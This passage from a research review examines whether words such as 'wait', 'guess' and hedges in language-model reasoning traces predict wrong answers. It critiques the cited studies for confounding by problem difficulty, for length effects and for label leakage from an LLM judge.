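Hwang and colleagues suggest that "wait" and "alternatively" are common in wrong traces because the model uses them to try to correct a faulty solution. The words could mark these failed attempts, but the averages don't show whether the model was trying to fix its solution or didn't know how to proceed.

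### When a second attempt changes the answer

Another approach is to count these words before and after a model corrects its answer. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, then gave them the question and their first answer, without the reasoning, and asked them to answer again. This raised QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 80.3% to 82.1%.

Tian and colleagues counted four words on AIME 2024 in both rounds. Average uses per response fell for all four: "but" from 68.3 to 44.8, "wait" from 67.9 to 51.0, "maybe" from 23.7 to 15.8 and "therefore" from 43.8 to 29.5. They interpret this as a sign that the model becomes more confident and decisive. However, QwQ-32B's average response on the same test also got shorter, from 13,566 to 9,608 tokens. At those lengths, the rate of "wait" rose slightly, from 5.0 to 5.3 per 1,000 tokens. "Therefore", their one marker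 of decisiveness, fell by 33%, more than "wait" did.

When both attempts were wrong, the first contained an average of 131.4 uses of "wait", nearly double the average for all responses, and the second contained 110.8. When the first answer was wrong and the second was right, "wait" was more common in the second attempt. Tian and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign of careful reanalysis, and it is the best evidence in this group of studies that the word can accompany a successful correction.

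But they also report a notable rise in "wait" when the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, which they interpret as growing uncertainty. A simpler explanation covers both this rise and the one when the model corrected a wrong answer. The model's context includes its old answer, and to give a different answer, it has to reject that one, which is the kind of thing "wait" is used for. If so, a reader could take more uses of "wait" as a sign that the answer is likely to change, but couldn't tell from them whether the change is for the better.

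### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

All these comparisons mix responses to different questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* includes a comparison of responses to the same question. It takes questions from the MATH dataset on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had shown self-reflection in at least one of eight attempts, samples 100 responses to each, and compares the accuracy of the responses with and without self-reflection for each question.

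R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model it was trained from, but on nearly half of the questions, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. The researchers conclude that reflection does not necessarily imply higher accuracy when the model answers, though they say it may have helped the model explore during training.

This result gives reason to doubt that reflection is a mark of skill, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless. On an easy question, responses with and without reflection may all be correct, and a tie counts as "no more accurate". Reflection could therefore help on most of the questions where accuracy could improve, and the result could still be the same. Reflection could also make no difference, since chance alone would put the reflective group ahead about half the time. Small groups make the comparison noisier. If only 5 of the 100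 responses to a question contain reflection, one wrong answer among them lowers the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The paper's keyword list also leaves out "wait", so the result covers a narrower set of expressions than most of the other studies count.

### "Guess" and "stuck"

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for words that turn up in wrong answers without starting from a list. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. R1 got 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems and 8.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, while Claude got 69.1% and 9.2%.

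For each word, the researchers took the responses that contained it at least once and divided their accuracy by the model's average accuracy on that benchmark. A value of 1 means that the word carries no signal, and lower values mean that it goes with errors. They kept words that appeared in at least 300 responses for each model and benchmark. A selection of their results:

| Word | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | R1, Last Exam | Claude, Last Exam |
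|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| angle | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| however | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When R1 wrote "guess" on Omni-MATH, its accuracy was 0.42 × 72.5%, or about 30%. Claude's accuracy fell only to about 55% when it used the same word. The values for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain because few answers were right. On that exam, the margin of error for "guess" is 0.29 for R1 and 0.23 for Claude, so both values are only just distinguishable from 1.

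The word "angle" predicts errors without expressing doubt. R1 scored 65% on the geometry problems in Omni-MATH, below its average, so any word typical of geometry will be associated with wrong answers. "Stuck" and "guess" may also predict errors partly because they appear more often on harder questions.

"Wait" and "alternatively" do not appear among the words that lowered accuracy in all four columns. That is weaker evidence in their favour than it seems, because the measure records only whether a word is present. Suppose 97% of R1's traces on Omni-MATH contained "wait", and all of the other 3% were correct. The accuracy of the traces with "wait" would then be

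$$\frac{0.725 - 0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.716$$

which is 0.99 of the average. A word that is in nearly every trace can't score far below 1 on this measure, even if wrong traces use it five times as often.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measured backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point. By one of the paper's definitions, 93% to 96% of correct traces on AIME 2024 contained at least one backtrack, as did almost every wrong trace, so the presence of a backtrack is also a weak sign of whether an answer is right. The two groups differed much more near the end of the trace, where the probability of backtracking was 4% to 5% for right answers and 21% to 25% for wrong ones.

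#### How well the words predicted errors

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using only 25 of the most harmful words. They tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that guessing would score 50%. In the run they report in detail, it classified 68% of answers correctly on Omni-MATH and 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. When they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other, its accuracy was 61% to 62%. A simpler rule, which called an answer wrong if any of the five most harmful words appeared, reached 65% and 61%.

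These scores may be somewhat inflated. The researchers picked the 25 words because they were harmful on both benchmarks, apparently using all the responses, including those they later tested on. The transfer from one benchmark to the other is therefore less surprising than if they had chosen the words using only one.

The words still did better than the alternatives in the study:

- **Length.** On Omni-MATH, each extra 1,000 words of reasoning went with a drop in accuracy of 6.2% for R1 and 3% for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam there was no pattern. Adding length to the 25 words made the predictions worse.
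- **Sentiment.** Another model, o3-mini, scored the most positive and most negative moments in each trace. Accuracy on Omni-MATH was highest when the tone stayed level or lifted slightly, and on Humanity's Last Exam tone made no difference.
- **Hedging.** The share of sentences with a hedge such as "might" or "perhaps" had a correlation with accuracy of −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH. On Humanity's Last Exam the correlations were −0.10 and −0.04. All four are small, and the last is not statistically significant.
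- **Stated confidence.** This did barely better than guessing, at about 51% on both benchmarks. But the test was a harsh one. The researchers tossed a coin weighted by the model's stated confidence, so a model that nearly always claims to be sure gets nearly every answer marked as right. Ranking answers from most to least confident would have been fairer.

The models tested on Humanity's Last Exam failed more than nine in ten questions, and newer models score far higher. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues argue that length predicts errors only on tests that are moderately hard for the model. If they are right, the exam may now show a pattern, as Omni-MATH did for R1, and the lack of one in 2025 is weak evidence about current models.

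#### Do these words carry more signal than "wait"?

Newer work on hedging suggests that wrong answers may contain more of these words. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science, general knowledge and reasoning, with a separate dictionary of hedges and verifying phrases for each model. Of the 1,384 responses with no hedge, 96% were correct. Accuracy over all 5,455 responses was about 80%, so about 75% of the responses with a hedge were correct.

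The absence of hedges is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, while their presence is only weak evidence that it is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no hedges in 53% of its responses, compared with under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models and a third, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left hedges out. Models probably also hedge less on easy questions, so the 96% partly reflects how easy the questions were.

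The ratio of hedges to verifying phrases ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 75% of the time, averaged over models and benchmarks. That makes the ratio a fair predictor, about as good as asking the model how sure it is (75%) and better than trace length (70%).

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing hedges with self-correction words, adjusting for trace length, model and question. On one of its two tasks, wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On the other task, wrong answers also had more hedges, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. The rate of self-correction words did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers on either task.

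A reader who sees "I'm stuck" or "I'll guess" in a trace probably has better reason to distrust the answer than one who sees "wait". This is partly because the first two phrases are rarer. None of these studies tested whether "guess" would still be a stronger sign of a wrong answer than "wait" if researchers counted every use of both words in the same responses, per 1,000 tokens.

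## What remains of the link once difficulty and length are held fixed?

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* found that models in several families write more reflection words as problems get harder. Models also get more of the harder problems wrong, so reflection words would be correlated with wrong answers even if they had no effect on the answers.

In an invented set of 200 traces, half are on easy problems and half are on hard ones. The model solves 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it writes "wait".

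| Problems | Traces with "wait" | Right | Traces without "wait" | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

At both difficulty levels, accuracy is the same with or without the word. Traces that contain it are still 36 points less accurate overall, because most of them are on hard problems. Statisticians call this confounding, because difficulty affects both whether the word appears and whether the answer is correct.

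Now suppose that "wait" helps, and adds 5 points at each level. The model then gets 19 of the 20 easy traces with the word right and 28 of the 80 hard ones, or 47 in all. That is still 31 points below the traces without it. In general,

$$\text{pooled gap} = d + (h_1 - h_0)(a_{\text{hard}} - a_{\text{easy}})$$

where $d$ is the difference the word makes at each level, $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the shares of hard problems among traces with and without the word, and $a$ is the accuracy without the word. Here that is 5 + (0.8 − 0.2)(30 − 90) = −31. The word would have to add more than 36 points at each level to make the pooled gap positive, which is impossible on easy problems that the model already solves 90% of the time.

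### Over a million traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried to hold difficulty fixed across more than a million traces. They took small models that could already follow instructions and trained them with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for 1,000 steps on each of three tasks:

- **Maths**, with the 500 problems of MATH-500 as the test.
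- **Cryptic crosswords**, with 130 test clues that the researchers generated from templates.
- **Rush Hour**, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car, with 500 test boards.

At 20 checkpoints during training, the model attempted every test problem 8 times at each of four temperatures. This produced 640 traces per problem, or 723,200 traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B each added 160,000 maths traces, bringing the total to about 1.04 million.

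The researchers looked for "reasoning shifts" in two steps. A text search first picked out traces with at least one cue from a long list, including "wait", "actually", "instead", "recheck" and "doesn't fit". GPT-4o then read those traces and judged whether the model had revised its plan, for example by rejecting an earlier claim or switching method. Uncertain cases counted as having no shift. A shift here means a revision signaled by a marker, which is a narrower category than either markers or self-checking.

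Human annotators read 100 maths responses that contained no cue and found no shifts, so the text search probably misses little in this model. On 20 other examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of annotators 18 times (kappa 0.79). But 20 examples are too few to show whether GPT-4o makes different errors on right and wrong answers.

### How Rush Hour distorts the total

Across all three tasks, the 1.5B model was correct in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. The p-value for this difference is below 10⁻¹¹⁹⁸, which rules out chance, but the p-value could be just as small if the two groups of traces had different mixes of problems.

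| Task | Share of traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model solved only about 75 of its 320,000 Rush Hour attempts, and it shifted far more often there than on the other tasks. Rush Hour therefore accounts for about 83% of all traces with a shift but 41% of those without one. It corresponds to the hard problems in the invented example.

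If every trace in the table had the average accuracy for its task, whether or not it contained a shift, the pooled figures would be about 5.1% and 16.2%. So about 11 of the 14 percentage points between the two groups come from the mix of tasks. Pooling also hides the result for crosswords, where traces with a shift were right twice as often as those without one.

### Comparing traces on the same problem

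On maths alone, the gap is 18.4 points. Difficulty could still explain some of it, because MATH-500 ranges from simple exercises to hard competition problems. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore used problem fixed effects, which give each problem its own baseline:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j + \beta S + \gamma T$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a trace is right, $\alpha_j$ is the baseline for problem $j$, $S$ is 1 if the trace has a shift and 0 if not, and $T$ is the temperature. The baseline accounts for everything fixed about a problem, such as its topic and difficulty, so $\beta$ describes differences between traces on the same problem. The researchers then converted $\beta$ into an average change in percentage points.

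*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a simpler version of the same idea to study how much of a trace is devoted to reviewing earlier work. It takes 16 traces per question and subtracts the question's average from each trace's value. If the traces on one question average 10 markers, a trace with 14 scores +4. It scores correctness the same way, so if a quarter of the traces are right, a right answer scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. It then correlates the two sets of scores. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out, because they have no mix of right and wrong answers to compare.

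With fixed effects, the maths gaps shrink a great deal:

| Model | Raw gap (points) | Gap with problem fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.6 | −5.3 |

More than half of each gap disappears, and for Qwen2.5-7B more than three-quarters does. The rest is still too large to be chance. On the same maths problem, traces in which these models said they were changing plan were less likely to be right.

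When the researchers combined the two larger models in one regression, the adjusted gap was 14.6 points, larger than for either model alone. Llama shifts in 5.0% of its traces, against 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and solves fewer problems. The combined regression seems to have no term for the model, so the 14.6 points probably include part of the accuracy difference between the two models.

The traces on one problem also come from different stages of training. In a separate analysis at temperature 0.7, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for both the problem and the training step. The gap for the 1.5B model fell from 11.8 points to 6.2, so changes during training don't fully explain it. An appendix lists much smaller adjusted gaps, of 0.3 to 1.1 points, at lower temperatures. But each equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so these figures don't appear to be comparisons within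 a problem.

The researchers also counted every trace with a cue, without using the judge. At a temperature of 0.7, the raw maths gap was 4.0 points for cues alone and 13.9 for shifts that GPT-4o had confirmed. The gap for cues alone stayed negative with problem fixed effects. A cue by itself seems to be a weaker sign of a wrong answer than a cue followed by a real change of plan. This comparison is rough, because confirmed shifts make up 0.3% of maths traces here but 2.2% in the main results at the same temperature.

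### Crosswords point the other way

On crosswords, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate than those without one. With clue fixed effects, the advantage fell to 3.3 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.26). At a temperature of 0.7, traces with a shift were 3.1 points less accurate after adjustment. Neither adjusted figure deserves much weight, because only about 1,000 crossword traces had a shift.

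The prompt makes the crossword result even harder to interpret. It instructs the model to begin a new attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check fails. One of its worked examples rejects a first reading of the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", re-evaluates, and arrives at INSOLE. The same clue is in the test set, and in one of the paper's sample traces the model reproduces this solution almost word for word, which gives the trace both a shift and a right answer. Fixed effects can't remove the influence of this copying, because the traces that copy the example may be the only ones for this clue with a shift or a right answer.

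d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also searched for a stricter "aha moment". The model had to have failed a problem at nearly every earlier checkpoint and rarely shifted on it, and its traces with a shift now had to beat its average. Fewer than 1% of the combinations of maths problem and checkpoint qualified. In each maths example the paper prints, one trace in eight had a shift, and it was also the only one the model got right. When one trace in eight is right and one has a shift, they will be the same trace one time in eight by luck alone, so even these rare cases may not show insight.

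### Do the results apply to long traces?

The maths prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, and the search for cues alone flagged only 1.2% of the 1.5B model's maths traces. Nearly every trace from the reasoning models in earlier sections contains "wait", often dozens of times. A finding about whether a rare shift appears in a short trace may therefore not apply to the number of markers in a long one.

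D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran DeepSeek-R1 on the same maths problems. Depending on temperature, it was right in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of those without. These figures are not adjusted for the problem. R1 did worse here than on Omni-MATH, a harder collection on which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured 72.5% accuracy, so the set-up probably held it back, perhaps by cutting its reasoning short. The paper gives two incompatible rates for R1's shifts, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in an appendix. The results for the models they trained themselves are much stronger evidence.

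### Length and cut-off traces

Length can also link markers to wrong answers, even among problems of equal difficulty, because wrong responses tend to be longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this difference in length in nearly all the models it examined.

Part of the reason is that a response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong however good the reasoning was. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), 59.2% of responses reached the limit when it was set at 256 tokens, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 512 tokens, only 3.0% reached it and accuracy was 92.04%. At the lower limit, anyone comparing markers in right and wrong responses would mostly be comparing short solutions with long ones.

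Cut-off responses don't fully explain the pattern, because *A Sober Look* also found it well below the maximum length. It also isn't clear that they should be excluded. *Know When to Stop* describes two AIME 2025 problems on which a model reached the correct answer, then wrote phrases like "let me verify" and started over until it had no tokens left for the final answer. Excluding cut-off traces would discard these clear cases of harm from self-checking, but including them would also count sound solutions that only needed more tokens. Reporting the results both ways would show how much they depend on this choice.

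### Traces of similar length

*Know When to Stop* compares right and wrong traces of similar length. The researchers sampled 32 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model, and sorted the 960 traces into five equal groups by word count. Within each group, they compared four signals per 100 words:

| Signal | What the search looks for | Right and wrong traces of similar length |
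|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "wait", "hmm", "actually", "hold on" | about 0.5 in both |
| Abandonment | "alternatively", "dead end", "let me try another" | below 0.08 in both |
| Contradiction | "which is impossible", "can't be right" | below 0.05 in both, somewhat higher in wrong traces |
| Recomputation | the same number at least three times in calculations | 1.5 to 3 times as high in wrong traces, except in the longest group |

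The paper concludes that wrong traces contain more "unproductive self-reflection" than right ones, even at the same length. But most of that difference comes from recomputation, a count of repeated numbers. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 recomputations per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. Hedging, which includes "wait", hardly differed. The paper also reports that "alternatively" is 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces, but this comparison uses raw counts, which don't adjust for length.

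The groups hold length only roughly constant. Dividing the paper's counts by its rates suggests that in the shortest group, wrong traces averaged about 3,000 words and right ones about 2,700. The groups don't hold the problem constant either. The shortest group probably contains mostly easy problems, and its wrong traces may come from the few problems that involve a lot of arithmetic, where numbers recur anyway. The researchers had 32 traces per problem, so they could have settled this by comparing traces on the same problem.

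*The Shape of Overthinking* handles length differently, by comparing traces at the same fraction of the way through. In the final stretch of AIME 2024 traces, the probability of backtracking was 1.6% to 1.7% for right answers and 9.5% to 9.9% for wrong ones. On AIME 2025 it was about 1% and 5%, respectively. The paper takes this as evidence that the difference is not only a side effect of length. That seems fair for backtracking, but near the end of a trace, a model that has found an answer is usually writing it up, while one that hasn't is still searching. Earlier backtracks seemed to be a much weaker sign of a wrong answer. By one of the paper's definitions, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

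### Adjusting for puzzle, model and length together

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* adjusts for all three in a single regression:

$$\text{words per 1,000 characters} = \beta\,(\text{correct}) + \lambda \log(\text{length}) + \text{model} + \text{puzzle}$$

The model term controls for each model's usual habits, and the puzzle term is a fixed effect like those for maths problems. The data are existing traces from two tasks. In H-ARC, the solver works out a rule from coloured grids. In Cortes, the solver makes yes-or-no judgements about relations.

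H-ARC is the task where wrong answers clearly contained more hedges. The estimated difference is 0.43 per 1,000 characters (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69), or about one extra hedge every 400 words. The list of hedges includes "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so the result is partly about "wait". It conflicts with *Know When to Stop*, which found similar hedging rates in right and wrong answers. The two papers used different tasks, models and word lists, any of which could explain the disagreement.

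The result on Cortes was inconclusive. Each model made only five to eight errors there, so the interval was wide, from 0.82 fewer hedges in wrong traces to 2.45 more. The paper counts self-corrections such as "scratch that" separately. On both tasks, their rate differed between wrong and correct traces by an estimated one phrase or so per half a million characters.

The dataset contains only one answer per model for each puzzle, so the regression compares different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. It relies on puzzles where the models' results differed, such as those that DeepSeek-R1 got right and QwQ-32B got wrong. If QwQ-32B hedges more than usual on the kinds of puzzle it is bad at, the model term won't remove that effect. Right answers were also scarce on H-ARC, where QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400 puzzles.

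In the same data, length and difficulty are closely linked. By the paper's estimates for H-ARC, traces on a puzzle that every model failed would be about 3.4 times as long as traces on one that every model solved. Among traces on the same puzzle, wrong ones were only about 26% longer than right ones. On Cortes, every model's wrong traces were longer on average, but with the puzzle held fixed, right traces were longer. That reversal is fragile because there were few errors, and it disappeared when the researcher analysed the models together with human participants.

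### An early mistake can produce both the word and the wrong answer

None of these adjustments shows that the words do harm. The invented example also applies to 200 traces on a single problem if the hard problems are replaced by traces with a mistake in the first few steps, and the easy problems by traces without one. Traces with an early mistake more often end in a wrong answer, and they also contain more "wait" because the model has more to recheck. Every number stays the same, including the 31-point gap against "wait", even though the word adds 5 points. Problem fixed effects can't correct for these mistakes, because they vary between traces on the same problem.

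There is good evidence that early mistakes often lead to wrong answers. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) had models answer based only on their first reasoning step. When that answer was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures begin early and that most of the extra length in wrong traces comes afterwards, in plausible steps that build on the error. However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* also found that models wrote about as much after a correct first step as after an incorrect one, so an early mistake may explain the wrong answer better than the extra length.

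d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe shifts as "generally harmful" to accuracy, but they also call them symptoms of unstable reasoning. The second description fits their observations better. A shift that responds to an existing error could be associated with an 8-point drop in accuracy and still rescue some traces.

Adjusting for length raises a different problem, because the words may affect accuracy by making traces longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether models write more because a question is hard or whether the extra writing introduces errors. Suppose each "wait" starts another round of work, and models tend to abandon correct answers or run out of tokens in long traces. The word would then lower accuracy by adding length, and comparing traces of equal length would hide that harm. The same comparison would hide the benefit if the extra rounds were useful.

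Matching on length can also create a link where there was none. For example, two traces might both be 8,000 tokens long, one because the model kept writing "wait" on an easy problem and the other because a hard problem needed that many. The first is more likely to be right, so among traces of this length "wait" would look helpful. Holding the problem fixed as well removes this bias, which is one reason to prefer the regressions in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* to the length groups in *Know When to Stop*.

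*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes an experiment to get around these difficulties. Researchers would give the same model the same problem many times, choose a token limit at random for each run, and ask for an answer in the same way when the reasoning ended. The quantity of interest is

$$p(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(B = b), \text{model}, \text{problem})$$

where "do" means that the researchers set the limit $B$ themselves. Because chance decides the limit, problems and early slips would be spread evenly across the short and long runs. The experiment would show whether more reasoning helps, though not whether "wait" does. For that, researchers have to add or remove the word itself, as d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did when they prompted their models for a second attempt with a sentence that begins with "Wait".

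## Do labels for what the model does predict correctness better than words?

Word lists may detect self-checking poorly, or self-checking itself may be a poor sign of a correct answer. To separate these possibilities, researchers label what each part of a trace does, regardless of its wording, and test whether the labels correlate with correct answers.

### Nine behaviours and their lift

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight read only text, and seven also read images. About half were "thinking" models, trained to write long traces, and most of the others were instruct models, which answer more directly. The text models answered questions from LogiQA2 (logic), MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro (14 subjects), and the seven image models answered questions from three benchmarks with images.

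GPT-4o read each response and marked nine behaviours as present or absent. For each behaviour $b$, the researchers then calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

These are the results for the 8,282 traces from text models:

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Lift (points) |
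|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | uses suitable facts or methods | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 |
| Confidence calibration | certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Self-awareness | notices missing information | 95.2% | 42.5% | +52.7 |
| Goal tracking | keeps track of progress towards a goal | 76.8% | 24.3% | +52.5 |
| Evidence citation | ties claims to the question | 70.9% | 21.8% | +49.1 |
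| Planning | breaks the problem into parts | 67.1% | 40.8% | +26.3 |
| Self-correction | revises an earlier step or claim | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | considers alternatives or cases | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | expresses doubt or confusion | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |

The three behaviours at the bottom are the ones that reflection and transition words suggest, and they also distinguish thinking models from the others. On MATH-500, thinking models corrected themselves in 54.6% of traces and acknowledged uncertainty in 43.5%, compared with 12.5% and 8.1% for the other models. Confidence calibration was about equally common in both groups. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which training greatly amplifies some behaviours, but not the ones most closely tied to correct answers.

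The low ranking holds for frontier models as well as small ones. The researchers labelled the visible responses of seven frontier models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Uncertainty acknowledgment had a lift of −23 points, hypothesis testing −3 and self-correction +14.

### One word, two behaviours

Nyandwi and colleagues list "wait" and "actually" among the surface markers of self-correction. Typical markers of uncertainty include "I'm not sure" and "maybe", but in their sample traces "wait" introduces both behaviours.

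In one trace, the model adds up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to 99 − 100. It gets −50, tries a different grouping, and gets −51. It then writes "Wait, now I'm confused", recounts, and finds that it left out the 1 at the start. Its final answer, −50, is correct. In another trace, the model has to work out which way a figure skater ends up facing if she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. That is six and a quarter turns, so the answer is east. The model's first answer is west, and it then writes "Wait" several times as it switches between west and east. It also writes that it is confused, in almost the same words as in the sum, and its final answer is wrong.

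The label for doubt applies whenever the model expresses doubt, even if it never resolves it. The label for self-correction applies only when the model replaces something, which it can usually do only after finding a specific fault, so the definition already includes some success. Even so, a correction isn't necessarily what made the answer right. In the sum, the first grouping had already given −50, and the model fixed its check and kept that answer.

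A count of "wait" combines self-correction and expressed doubt. Suppose that half the traces with "wait" had the accuracy of traces with a self-correction (71.3%) and half had the accuracy of traces with expressed doubt (51.4%). Their combined accuracy would be 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.9% for all text traces, so the word would seem not to predict correctness. In real traces, the behaviours often occur together. When one of the three low-lift behaviours is present, each of the others is also present 58% to 80% of the time, so many traces contain both doubt and correction.

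### Self-correction on the same question

Lift pools easy and hard questions. To hold difficulty fixed, Nyandwi and colleagues took 250 MATH-500 problems and sampled eight traces on each from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small text model. For every problem with both kinds of trace, they subtracted the accuracy of traces without the behaviour from the accuracy of traces with it, then averaged the differences:

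| Behaviour | Thinking version, points (95% interval) | Instruct version, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +26.7 (20.3 to 33.4) | +7.8 (3.5 to 12.1) |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 (1.7 to 8.2) | +2.8 (−3.1 to 8.5) |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.6 (−2.1 to 3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) |

In the thinking version, expressed doubt did not predict correctness among answers to the same problem. That fits the researchers' view that expressed uncertainty rises with problem difficulty. Self-correction looks much more favorable to correctness in this comparison than in the pooled figures.

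The 27-point advantage calls for some caution because it weights every problem equally, even when only one of a problem's eight traces lacks a self-correction. The advantage may also shrink in larger models. In a family of vision-language models tested on MathVista, the pooled lift of self-correction fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion.

The result also conflicts with d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's finding that traces with a change of plan were 5 to 8 points less accurate than others on the same maths problem. Their models had at most 750 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for a correction to lead to the right answer, while Qwen3-4B had up to 16,384. They also looked for changes of plan, which a model can make without having found an error. Either difference could explain the conflict, as could the fact that Nyandwi and colleagues' judge had the right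 answers.

### Recovery after a failure

Self-correction should matter most when something has gone wrong. GPT-4o also marked seven kinds of failure, such as a factual error, a logical failure or a misreading of the question. On MATH-500, the recovery rate, meaning the accuracy of traces with at least one failure, was 40.8% for thinking models and 17.8% for the others. Among 4,778 traces with a failure, those with a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to be right.

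This is the paper's best evidence that correcting a step is useful, though it covers only part of the data. GPT-4o found one type of failure, logical failures, in 7,143 traces, so the 4,778 can't include every trace with a failure. The 4,778 figure fits the vision-language models better than the text models.

A larger problem is that one of the seven failures is the "lucky guess", in which the model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery by definition. On MATH-500, lucky guesses made up 7.9% of the thinking models' traces, and the paper's other figures imply that all recoveries together made up about 12%. If so, in around two-thirds of the recoveries on that benchmark, the judge thought the reasoning never became correct. Excluding lucky guesses would give a cleaner measure of whether self-correction repairs errors.

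### A judge that knew the answer

The study's most striking figures are for confidence calibration. Accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o labelled it present in a trace and 20.0% when it was absent. But GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each trace, so there is a risk of label leakage: the answer could have influenced the labels that are meant to predict correctness.

A hypothetical example shows how much leakage can inflate the lift. Out of 100 traces, 60 are right. A judge ignores the reasoning, labels 48 of the 60 right traces "well calibrated" at random, and labels none of the wrong ones. Accuracy is then 100% with the label and 23% (12 out of 52) without it. The lift is 77 points, close to the real figure, even though the label carries no information about confidence.

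The wrong answers give the strongest reason to suspect leakage. A model that ends a shaky solution with "I'm not sure, but I'll guess 12" has matched its confidence to its reasoning, so the label should appear on many wrong answers. The text models gave about 3,150 wrong answers, and about 970 of those traces expressed doubt. GPT-4o marked confidence as well calibrated in only about 20 of all the wrong answers, or 0.6%. Some of the 970 may have expressed doubt early and ended too confidently, but it seems very unlikely that nearly all of them did.

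Nyandwi and colleagues reply with an analysis of lucky guesses, which shows that the label measures more than whether the answer is right. If the judge were just copying correctness, it would mark confidence as well calibrated in lucky guesses too. In the text models, it did so for only 3.4% of lucky guesses, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning.

That reply rules out only the simplest kind of leakage. If the judge used "calibrated" to mean "sound reasoning that reached the right answer", lucky guesses would not get the label, as was the case in the data, but accuracy among traces with the label would still be almost 100%. The judge also decided which traces were lucky guesses during the same reading, so a poor impression of the reasoning could have influenced both labels.

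The other checks leave the problem open:

- **Same-question comparison.** Calibrated traces were 31 points more accurate in the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, but a leak affects this comparison as much as the pooled one.
- **Random errors.** The ranking held up when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. Leakage is a systematic error, which random flips can't imitate.
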